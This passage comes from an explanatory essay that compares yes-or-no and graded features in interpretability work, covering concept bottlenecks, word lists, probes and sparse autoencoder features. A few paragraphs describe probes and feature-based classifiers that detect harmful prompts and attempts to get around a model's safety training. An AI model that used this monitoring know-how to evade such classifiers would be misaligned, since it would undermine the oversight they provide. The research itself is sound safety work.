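This control removes most of the benefit of soft scores. With 45 bird concepts, the method raised accuracy from 46.5% to 47.4%, while a tree that could use soft scores everywhere reached 55.6%. With scores from joint training and λ set to 1, the restricted tree reached 56.4%, but those scores no longer represent the concept predictor's confidence, so a cut-off of 70% is harder to interpret.

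Another option is to penalise leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this reduced task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

Hybrid models add unlabelled units for information that the labelled concepts miss, but the labelled units can still encode that information. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model on three independent concepts, labelled only two, and added an unlabelled unit for the third. The unit didn't consistently learn the missing concept, and the two labelled units still predicted it with an AUC of almost 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. They trained the model jointly, without the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga later proposed. Opsahl and Antun found that hybrids were generally the most accurate when training data was scarce, but they designed theirs for performance, not interpretability.

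### Can hard concepts leak?

A hard concept can leak information through its mistakes if c in the leakage formula means the true concept. It can't leak if c means the thresholded reading, because ĉ and c are then the same. Suppose the model in the two-concept example reads concept 1 as present whenever either concept is present. The reading is right 75% of the time, but it always equals the answer, so it leaks 0.5 bit, the same as the soft score. Joint training with a small λ rewards such mistakes, but independent training doesn't.

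According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), hard concepts leak information, but less than soft ones. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more broadly, as any information outside the set of concepts, and treats hard concepts as an ad hoc way to limit leakage.

Some models described as hard don't apply a threshold. Park's hard model draws 0s and 1s at random, with the scores as probabilities, and averages the answers. In the two-concept example, suppose the answer predictor gives yes a probability of 0.35 when it receives a 0, and 1 when it receives a 1. The average is 0.415 for a score of 0.1 and 0.545 for a score of 0.3, so the hidden difference still changes the answer. Park's test with shuffled labels found no sign of this on CIFAR-100, but Parisini and colleagues warn that sampled concepts can carry such information unless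 the answer predictor learns independently.

Even a hard concept that doesn't leak can be useful for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random boundaries and treated the side each image fell on as a concept. They then trained models to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft scores |
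|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

None of these concepts means anything to a person, yet 100 of them in hard form were enough for 78% accuracy. Eight hard concepts would be enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, so high accuracy with hard concepts is weak evidence that the concepts explain the answer, especially when there are many of them.

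## Which form is easier for people to inspect and correct?

A correction in a concept bottleneck model applies to one input, so the concept predictor can make the same mistake on the next one. To stop a mistake from recurring, a person has to change the detector. This is easier with a word list than with a probe, mainly because people can read the list's parts. Whether the output is yes-or-no or graded matters less, and graded scores have some advantages.

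### What a correction changes

The month list wrongly matches "May I help you?". Deleting "May" fixes this and changes the feature's value only for texts that contain the word, so a person can search for the word to find every affected text before making the change. If the feature's value is log(1 + N), a text whose only match was "May" drops from 0.69 to 0, and a text with five matches, one of them "May", drops from 1.79 to 1.61. The person can also see that the list will no longer match "We moved in May".

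A linear probe has no entry to delete. The person instead labels the sentence as a negative example and trains the probe again, which changes its weights. For a probe with a logistic output, one training step of size η on a text with activation vector x and label y changes the score of any other text x′ by

η(y − p)(x·x′ + 1)

where p is the probability that the probe gave to x. The change is zero only if x·x′ happens to be −1, so nearly every text is affected.

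The probe from the first section had w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, and gave the text at (2, 1) a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Suppose a person marks that text as negative and the probe takes one gradient step with η = 0.5. The text's score falls to −0.95, as intended. But the score of another text at (2, 0), which was correctly 2, falls to −0.04, so the probe now misclassifies it. Training on the old examples at the same time would limit such damage, but the person still can't tell which texts will change without scoring them before and after.

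Thresholding the probe's output wouldn't make retraining any more local, but a graded score lets a person make a simpler correction by moving the threshold. Raising it from 2 to 3 changes the result only for texts that score between 2 and 3, and the person can read those before making the change. If the scores put 1,000 texts in the right order, the person can find the boundary by reading about ten of them, because each one halves the remaining range. With yes-or-no outputs, the person would have to read the flagged texts one by one.

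### Adding context to a word list

Jandot and colleagues provide the clearest side-by-side comparison. They kept a word list for people to edit and added a model of context. With their plain feature, one ambiguous term can spoil the whole list. Their "smoothed" feature measures the probability that a word in this position belongs to the list, given the words around it.

The context model uses ten windows, five on each side of the position. The nearest window on each side holds one word, the next two, the next four, and so on. If the doubling continues, this covers 31 words in each direction. The windows leave out the word itself. For each window, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, computes the log odds

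c = log(p(on the list | window)/p(not on the list | window))

and a logistic regression combines the ten results into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ₀ + θ₁c₁ + … + θ₁₀c₁₀)))

Nobody has to label any text for this, because the training examples are places in a large text collection where a listed term does or doesn't occur. If the list contains the names of the months, "May I help you" can turn up among the positive examples, but the contexts of the other eleven months presumably outweigh it.

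Jandot and colleagues ranked occurrences of "may" in a collection of web pages by this probability. The table shows six of them, and its first column gives the share of all occurrences that rank at least as high.

| Share of occurrences | Probability | Context | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | "june 2008 may 2008 april 2008" | month |
| 2.5% | 0.0200 | "on 24 may" | month |
| 5.0% | 0.0052 | "the following year, in may" | month |
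| 7.5% | 0.0024 | "rss may 13 macro madness" | probably month |
| 10.0% | 0.0018 | "as you may, or may not have noticed" | verb |
| 12.5% | 0.0017 | "the mp command set may or may not" | verb |

The scores rank the examples well but don't work as probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 would reject "on 24 may". Even a clear case gets only 2%, probably because month names are rare at any given position. A person reading the ranked list can still see where the months end. Jandot and colleagues expect a teacher to set the threshold between 0.0024 and 0.0052. That would exclude "may 13", which looks like a date, so a value just below 0.0024 seems better.

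In the table, fewer than one in ten occurrences of "may" seem to refer to the month, so deleting the word would remove far more false matches than real ones in this collection.

Graded scores can also suggest terms missing from a word list. This addresses the main weakness of word lists, which is that people forget terms. The researchers took all the words that weren't on the list and ranked them by the context model's average probability over each word's occurrences. For a list of only January, February and March, the top suggestions were eight of the other nine months, followed by misspellings, abbreviations, "may", and month names in German and French. "May" ranked lower than the other months because its average includes its uses as a verb. For a list of "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", the suggestions included "bassoon", "cello" and "ibanez", a brand of guitar.

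Smoothing makes editing the list less reliable. If someone deletes "May" and retrains the context model, "on 24 May" will probably still match, because its context resembles those of other months. That is convenient here, since the unwanted matches were of the verb "may". But deleting a term no longer guarantees that it will never match, and the list no longer shows everything the feature matches.

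### The teaching loop

Jandot and colleagues build word lists while they label documents, instead of writing all the lists in advance. In each round, the teacher labels a document and the model trains again. Sometimes the model still gets a labelled document wrong because none of its features separates that document from documents in the other class, a problem Jandot and colleagues call "feature blindness". The teacher then adds or changes a word list instead of labelling more documents. The loop ends when the model and the teacher nearly always agree.

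They advise teachers to look for documents that are likely to confuse the model and to choose features that will also prevent future errors. If the model fails on a text about a piano, for instance, the teacher should add a list of musical instruments rather than just "piano".

Graded outputs help people find confusing documents, because the interface can suggest those that the classifier scores close to 0.5. The interface also suggested documents that the current model and a second model classified differently, which works with yes-or-no outputs too.

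The researchers acted as teachers themselves, training one classifier to detect web pages about health and another to detect pages about music. They built 27 word lists for health in 2.4 hours and 24 for music in 1.7 hours. Adding features took 44% of that time for health and 31% for music, or about 2.3 and 1.3 minutes per list. They spent the rest labelling.

They then compared the plain lists, the smoothed lists and a "bag of words", which has a separate feature for every word. They trained all three kinds of classifier on the same 300 documents and used them to make predictions for 140,839 others.

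| Features | AUC, health | AUC, music | Accuracy, health | Accuracy, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 86.4% | 94.1% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Smoothed word lists | 95.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Bag of words | 93.3% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

AUC is more informative than accuracy here because only 4.3% of the test documents were positive for either topic, so a classifier that always answered no would have been right 95.7% of the time. Measured by AUC, the plain health lists ranked 13.6% of positive-negative document pairs in the wrong order, and smoothing reduced this to 4.9%. The smoothed lists also beat the bag of words on both topics, even though the researchers had chosen training documents that confused a bag-of-words classifier, which should have favoured the bag of words.

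This gain more likely came from context than from grading, so it doesn't show that graded features are better than yes-or-no ones. Smoothing let the feature use the surrounding words and match terms that weren't on the list. The probability was graded only at an intermediate step. Jandot and colleagues then applied a threshold to it and counted the matches, so the final feature was log(1 + N), just like the plain one.

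The word lists were much easier to read than the bag of words, which needed 6,932 words for health even after compression. When the bag of words was limited to fewer than 200 words, about as many as the lists contained, it did much worse. Jandot and colleagues found the hundred words with the largest weights easy to interpret, but write that the effect of adding or removing words beyond those is very difficult to predict. They think removing a word list has a more predictable effect, because the teacher added each list to separate particular documents. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also leave open whether the loop saves labelling effort and whether it produces more interpretable features. In the experiment, a fixed rule rather than a teacher set the thresholds, keeping the average number of matches per document constant.

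### Scoring a word list by similarity

A user can trace each of LIWC's percentages back to the words that produced it. This is harder for the program's summary variables, which, according to *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025), combine the percentages of other categories.

Garten and colleagues replaced the counting with a measure of similarity in *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018). Their method, Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR), uses a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. According to *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), experts write a short word list, and the method averages the vectors of its words. It then averages the vectors of the words in a text and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. A text can score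 high without containing any listed word, whereas LIWC would give it 0%.

People still edit a list of words, but an edit has a different effect. Suppose the list has n words with average vector m. Deleting a word with vector v moves the average to

m + (m − v)/(n − 1)

Deleting "May" from a list of twelve months moves the list's average vector by one eleventh of the distance between "May" and the original average. This can slightly change every text's score, including those of texts that contain no month. The deletion also might not do much to correct the score of "May I help you?", because an ordinary word embedding has only one vector for the month and the verb, and the text's own average still includes it.

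*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) applies the same word lists to Chinese posts from a fitness app in two ways, by exact matching and by a method similar to DDR. The researchers chose words for two opposite poles of each psychological concept, such as "energy" and "fatigue" for a person's physical state. The similarity method draws a line from the average vector of one pole to that of the other and measures how far along that line the text's average vector lies. The matching method subtracts negative matches from positive ones and divides by the total number of matches plus one.

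Three scholars rated 518 posts for how specific their goals were and 536 posts for physical state. The table gives the rank correlation of each method with these ratings and the share of posts that received a score.

| Concept | Correlation, matching | Correlation, similarity | Share scored, matching | Share scored, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity | 0.733 | 0.895 | 32.4% | 100% |
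| Physical state | 0.161 | 0.850 | 9.7% | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from posts that contain no listed word. The significance level Deng and Li report for the correlation of 0.161 is possible only if they included all 536 posts, so the posts without a match presumably all had the same score. If so, even a list that perfectly ordered the 9.7% of posts with a match could reach a correlation of only √(1 − 0.903³) = 0.51, assuming no ties in the human ratings. For goal specificity the maximum is 0.83, and exact matching came fairly close to it. Longer lists would raise both maximums, since these lists had only 232 words in total for seven concepts.

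Reading the word list behind a similarity score is a poor guide to what the score measures, even though people wrote every word on the list. Deng and Li used separate word lists for four sources of self-confidence, such as past success and encouragement from others. Across 2.7 million weekly collections of posts, the correlations between the four scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. The scores mostly rise and fall together, although someone who read the lists would expect four fairly different measurements.

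*Surveying the Dead Minds* notes that a later method, Contextualized Construct Representation, has outperformed both word lists and DDR on several concepts, including religiosity and moral values. It uses a model that produces vectors for whole sentences. As with Jandot and colleagues' smoothing, the method that agrees best with people's judgments is also harder for them to edit word by word.

### What people can see in a learned feature

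People have to infer the meaning of an SAE feature from examples. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this with image models, in three experiments with 481 participants in total. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

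Some participants judged single neurons, and others judged directions from a dictionary learned with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method related to the SAE.

| Model and test | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, first version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar objects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar objects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

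The second version of the test made it harder for participants to choose correctly just by recognizing objects. If all the strongly activating images show monkeys and the others don't, a participant can pick the new image with a monkey without noticing which visual pattern the feature detects. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images of the same kinds of objects, although they think this only partly solved the problem.

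The learned directions were easier to recognise, but both kinds of feature were real-valued, so the experiments don't compare yes-or-no features with real-valued ones. The strong examples came from the top 150 of 2,900 images, so they provide no evidence about weaker activations.

Predicting how strongly a feature will respond takes people more work. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at the five images that most strongly activated a feature, described the concept, and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to parts of other images. The researchers reduced an 11-point scale to low, medium and high to make the task manageable. They also tested only two features, bare tree branches and bodies of water, because even these took participants 25 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours to check a thousand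 features.

Tools can reduce the work by showing people the features that matter most for a task. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort texts into categories. The example model labels news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology, and its sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features. For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and shows how often the model mislabels them. A user can, for example, rank the features by how often the model predicts business when the true label is science and technology.

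SAEfarer also plots the model's predictions against a feature's activation strength. For a feature that fires on sports statistics, the model gave a high probability to sports at every strength. A user would learn about as much from a yes-or-no version of this feature.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each explored the news model for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful but had trouble confirming what a feature meant. The tool showed only short snippets, and a feature's strength can depend on words outside the snippet, so pasting a snippet into the test box didn't always reproduce the activation. The snippets also made it hard to tell whether the model or the article's label was wrong. Some participants doubted the quality of the SAEs, partly because of features like these. A word-list match is easier to check because it depends only on the matching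 word.

### Misses that examples don't show

Reading the texts on which a feature fires can reveal its false alarms but not its misses, which are in other texts. Someone who sees a feature fire on fifteen harmful requests may label it "harmful requests" without learning that it doesn't fire on many others. A word list can miss just as much, but a person can read it and notice that an entry such as "Sept." is missing.

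Tian, Tian and Hu measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. The researchers gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and recorded how often the feature fired on them. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't cause a low result.

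They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because ten texts are a small sample. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer of them about 3% of the time. But it would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

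Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, people rated new texts without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Larger dictionaries had more misses. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" does not fire on texts where a more specific one such as "algebra" does. The true averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

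They counted only whether a feature fired, so their results don't show whether the missed texts scored just below the threshold, where a person could recover them by lowering it, or far below. With the scores from before the SAE sets them to zero, a user could rank the texts on which the feature didn't fire and read the near misses first, much as Jandot and colleagues' teacher can read the contexts of "may".

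### Removing a feature

People can also correct a model by switching off some of its features. Marks, Rager and colleagues propose a method for this, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). SHIFT first finds the SAE features that influence a classifier's answer. A person then looks through them and removes those that shouldn't matter. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that guesses someone's profession from a text and relies partly on gender. A person using SHIFT would remove features that detect feminine pronouns. Nobody has to know about the problem in advance or collect new labelled examples.

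The effect of such a removal is easier to trace than that of retraining. If a feature has strength f and direction d, removing it changes the activation vector from x to x − f·d. The score of a linear classifier with weights w then falls by

f(w·d)

On texts where the feature doesn't fire, f is exactly zero, so removing an SAE feature changes nothing, much like deleting a term from a word list. Removing a probe's direction changes the activations on almost every text, because almost every activation vector has some component along it. The form of the output matters here because the SAE's built-in threshold keeps the correction local, even though the feature is graded above that threshold.

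Removing the pronoun feature also has no effect on texts where its activation falls below the threshold, so the classifier can still use the person's gender there. Someone who inspects only the texts that activate the feature won't notice this.

Participants in Kerrigan and colleagues' study could inspect features but not remove them, so the study doesn't show whether different people would make the same corrections or how often they would remove something useful.

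### Descriptions that a program tests and revises

People can correct a feature's description instead of changing the feature. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, publishes descriptions that a language model writes in one pass from examples that activate the feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments to this process. A language model proposes several descriptions and writes a sentence to test each one. The system measures how strongly the feature fires on the sentence, and the language model then accepts the description, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. This continues until every description has been accepted or rejected, or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

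Neuronpedia described one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The system tested "won't" and "don't", found that the feature didn't fire on either, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". The experiments confirmed that another feature fires on locks in program code but not on a sentence about a door lock.

Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's on generative and predictive accuracy. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a description that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known strength. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, as in Cunningham and colleagues' test. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, generative accuracy was 0.59 for their descriptions and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, and predictive accuracy was 0.71 and 0.64. They tested only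 ten features per layer.

Generative accuracy improved more, and it is the measure that most resembles the system's own procedure, since both involve writing sentences and checking whether the feature fires. It also rewards narrow descriptions. If a month feature were described as "the word March", every sentence written from that description might activate the feature, even though the description leaves out the other eleven months. Such omissions lower predictive accuracy, which may be part of why it improved less.

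*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train a model that writes descriptions directly from a feature's vector. For each feature, the model proposes several descriptions, another model writes texts from each, and the description's score is the strongest activation that any of its texts produces. The first model is then trained to prefer the best description to one that sounds plausible but scores clearly lower. After two rounds of training, its descriptions had generative accuracy about 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the better of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all six layers tested.

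Activation strength is useful in this training because it can rank two descriptions whose texts both activate the feature, whereas yes-or-no feedback would score them equally. But only the strongest activation counts, so the training favours descriptions of what activates a feature most. For a feature like Claude's "Golden Gate Bridge", which other landmarks activate more weakly, this would reward a label that fits the strongest activations but leaves most of the feature's activations unexplained.

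## Which form serves better as input or starting point for another model?

Someone with a month detector can reuse it in two ways. They can run it on each e-mail and pass its output to a second model, such as one that finds appointments. Training then changes only the second model, and a yes-or-no output can work about as well as a graded one. Or they can copy the detector's weights into the second model and let training change those too. In that case, a hard threshold prevents training from improving the detector, so they have to replace the threshold with something smoother.

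### Summing and binarising SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested binarised features as fixed inputs. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 16,000 to 131,000 features each, on tasks such as recognising toxic messages and prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. For each feature, they added up the strengths on all n tokens of a text:

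F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The binarised version replaced F with 1 if it was greater than 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicted the text's label from all the features. Other versions kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before adding them up.

With all features included, the binarised sums did better than both a probe on the model's activations and TF-IDF, a classic method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. They also matched the best of the versions that kept only the strongest features, though binarising could lower the score in those versions. Gallifant and colleagues made the binarised sum of all features their default because it performs well without having to select features.

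The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. The formula uses 1, but the discussion describes a binarised feature as one triggered "above zero". A feature that fires once at a strength of 0.9 passes a threshold of 0 but not 1, while one that fires on six tokens at 0.2 each passes both, because its strengths add up to 1.2. A threshold of 1 therefore favours features that fire repeatedly, which is easier in a long text. The SAEs use JumpReLU, so any nonzero strength is above the feature's built-in threshold. The two rules would agree if all those built-in thresholds were at least 1.

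Binarising also puts all features on the same scale, which may explain part of its success. The logistic regression penalises the sum of its squared weights. Suppose one feature's sum is usually 0 or 1 and another's is usually 0 or 10. To raise the classifier's score by 1, the first feature needs a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the penalty is 100 times smaller for the second. The classifier will therefore tend to rely on features with large sums, whether or not they are the most informative. Rescaling the sums would be a useful third version to test, because it would reduce this bias without discarding the activation strengths.

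Pooling might account for the difference in results between the SAE features and the plain probe, because the SAE features came from every token while the probe used only the last token's activations.

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used one model's features to predict whether another model would answer a question correctly. Binarised features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model predicted the success of a 9-billion-parameter model nearly as well as the larger model's own features did, and sometimes better. The F1 was above 0.80 when questions had their original context, and fell by about 20% when the researchers altered it. The small model's features may simply show which questions are hard for any model.

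### Letting a decision tree choose the threshold

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary notes that Anthropic published in 2024, describes classifiers that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Some were decision trees with questions of the form "is this feature's strength above t?", and training set the value of t for each question.

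In the small tree in the notes, all thresholds were close to zero, so each question was effectively whether a feature had fired. People can read such a tree easily. For example, one of its three features fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens.

The thresholds near zero suggest that even weak activations were informative here, unlike those of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. If weak activations had fallen mostly on harmless prompts, a higher threshold would have separated the prompts better. But the thresholds don't show that the strengths were useless, because a tree picks one split at a time, and near zero is an obvious place to split a feature that is zero on most texts.

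The trees had a lower AUC than logistic regression. The thresholds are one possible reason. Another is that the full trees applied at most five tests to each prompt, while logistic regression can combine weak evidence from many features.

SAE features and raw activations performed similarly as inputs to logistic regression. With the maximum taken over all tokens, features did slightly better on prompts written by a language model, and raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Where features did worse, adding the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, closed the gap.

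Surprisingly, the residual alone performed about as well as the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage could explain this, because it leaves part of each feature in the residual. In the one-feature example from earlier, with λ at 4, the remainder is 2 whenever the feature fires, however strongly. If their explanation is right, the residual contains something close to a yes-or-no copy of each feature, which was enough for this task.

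### Indicators for statistical tests

A statistical test can also take features as its input, as Carlson (2025, revised November 2026) proposes for economics in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. In a typical study, half of the participants read information about a policy, and then all of them write down their thoughts. The researcher wants to know which concepts the information made more or less common in their responses, without having to guess those concepts in advance.

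Carlson runs each response through a language model with an SAE, takes each feature's maximum over the tokens, and records 1 if that maximum is above zero. This produces about 10,000 indicators per response. Carlson then compares the two groups with a separate test for each indicator.

Carlson discards strength as "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property" of these features. The average of an indicator is the share of responses in which the concept appears. If the average for a politics feature rises by 0.10, 10 percentage points more of the responses mention politics, provided the feature's label is right. A rise of 0.10 in average strength has no such meaning. Carlson still uses the strengths to choose the examples from which a language model writes each label.

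Running thousands of tests will produce many false findings unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests. In Carlson's example, the information truly affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if the tests detect all 100, a 5% false positive rate adds 495 false findings, which make up 83% of all findings.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this is very strict. If each group has 300 people and a concept appears in 10% of one group's responses and 20% of the other's, the difference is 3.5 standard errors. That would be convincing in a single test, but with the correction for 10,000 tests, it would have to be about 4.6. Carlson therefore uses a less strict rule, which limits the probability of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k.

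Indicators will miss some real effects. If most people already sound a little angry and the information makes them furious, the anger indicator barely changes. Indicators also depend on length. A feature that fires independently on each token with a probability of 0.1% fires at least once in 4.9% of 50-token responses but in 18% of 200-token responses. If the information makes people write more, many indicators will rise even if no concept has become more common per word. Pooling causes this second problem, not the threshold, since the maximum strength would also rise with length.

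### When plain probes do better

Choosing between binary and graded SAE features matters less if a probe on raw activations does better than both. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with raw activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained each SAE probe, a logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

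They then imitated a user who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. This user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option made the final results slightly worse on average. SAE probes also did not improve results on average when there were few training examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

Pooling made a large difference. With only the last token, SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. With the maximum over all tokens, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the plain probe use all tokens as well, with the score

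a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t, and v is a vector of weights, as in an ordinary probe. The numbers aₜ add up to 1 and are proportional to e^(q·xₜ), so training can adjust the vector q to give more weight to the tokens that matter. Against this stronger baseline, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

They also tried binarising the SAE features, but it didn't help significantly. This conflicts with the more favourable results of Gallifant and colleagues, but the two studies differ in many ways.

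| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in each classifier | all, at least 16,000 | 16 or 128 |
| Pooling of SAE features | sum over tokens | last token or maximum |
| Tokens used by the plain probe | last one only | last one, or all with learned weights |
| Binarising | works well with all features | no significant gain |
| SAE features compared with plain probes | usually better | usually worse |

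Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the feature selection method may explain the conflict. The weaker baseline probably also contributed to their better results, but it can't explain why binarising worked well in one study and made no difference in the other. Features that are binary from the start might also behave differently, as in the sparse probing by Quirke and colleagues, because the dictionary can adapt to the restriction.

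Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that SAEs can lose information before anyone applies a threshold to their output. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of requests, including unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new requests. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features did, but it performed clearly worse than the plain probe on the new requests.

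They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which uses every active feature at its full strength. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than the plain probe's on the familiar kind of test data, but 0.048 lower on the new requests. There it ranked about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for the plain probe. Binarising can't have caused this loss, because the reconstruction kept the features' strengths. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the loss only to 0.039.

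The SAE features helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the flaw before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the plain probe too.

Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, argues that such experiments are a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Marks would prefer experiments in which people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

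Tests on artificial data support this concern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. If a dictionary lacks the relevant feature, keeping the activation strengths can't make up for it.

### Why a threshold blocks training

The form of the output matters more when training also changes the detector. Suppose a detector computes a score s = w·x + b, passes it through a function g, and gives the result to a second model. If g is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold γ, w gets no gradient. Quirke and colleagues had this problem with their binary features. The second model's weights can still change, so a threshold doesn't cause this problem when the detector is fixed.

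Quirke and colleagues kept the step and used a sigmoid only for the gradient. Another solution is to use the sigmoid for the output as well,

g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − γ)/T))

whose slope is g(1 − g)/T. The temperature T determines how closely the curve resembles a step. The table shows what happens to a text whose score is 0.2 above the threshold.

| Temperature T | Output at 0.2 above the threshold | Slope at 0.2 above | Slope at the threshold |
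|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000002 | 25 |

When a text's score is 0.2 from the threshold, a temperature of 1 gives it nearly the same output as a text at the threshold. At 0.01, its output is almost exactly yes-or-no, but the text has practically no influence on training, while a text right at the threshold has a very large one. The slope at this score is greatest at a temperature of about 0.13. No single temperature suits all texts, because their scores lie at different distances from the threshold. One option is to start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, so that the detector can improve early on and ends up nearly binary.

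Graded outputs avoid most of this problem. A probe's raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so every text can contribute to training. The ReLU of an ordinary SAE has a slope of 1 above its threshold and 0 below it, so only texts on which the feature fires can change the detector.

All these versions start with the same w. The yes-or-no and graded starting points differ in the function applied after the weights, and people can switch between them when training ends.

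### Rules and word lists as starting weights

A word list has no trained weights to copy, but people can write equivalent weights by hand. Suppose a network has one input for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. Every month name gets a weight of 4, every other word gets 0, and the constant b is −2. After the logistic function, a text without a month name gets an output of 0.12, and a text with one month name gets 0.88. This is the same as a sigmoid with a threshold of 0.5 matches and a temperature of 0.25. Larger weights would reproduce the list more exactly but would be harder to train.

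The same method works for rules that combine conditions. With a weight of 4 on each of two conditions and a constant of −6, the output is 0.88 if both are true and at most 0.12 otherwise.

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, turned whole sets of rules into networks this way. They added connections with weights near zero so that the networks could also learn patterns missing from the rules. On two problems from molecular biology, the trained networks did better on new examples than a wide range of other learning methods.

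Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, started from regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of words. They converted each pattern into a machine that reads one word at a time, then converted that machine into the weights of a recurrent neural network. The network can classify texts before any training because it already approximates the patterns. It clearly outperformed earlier neural methods when there were few or no labelled texts, and it stayed competitive when there were many.

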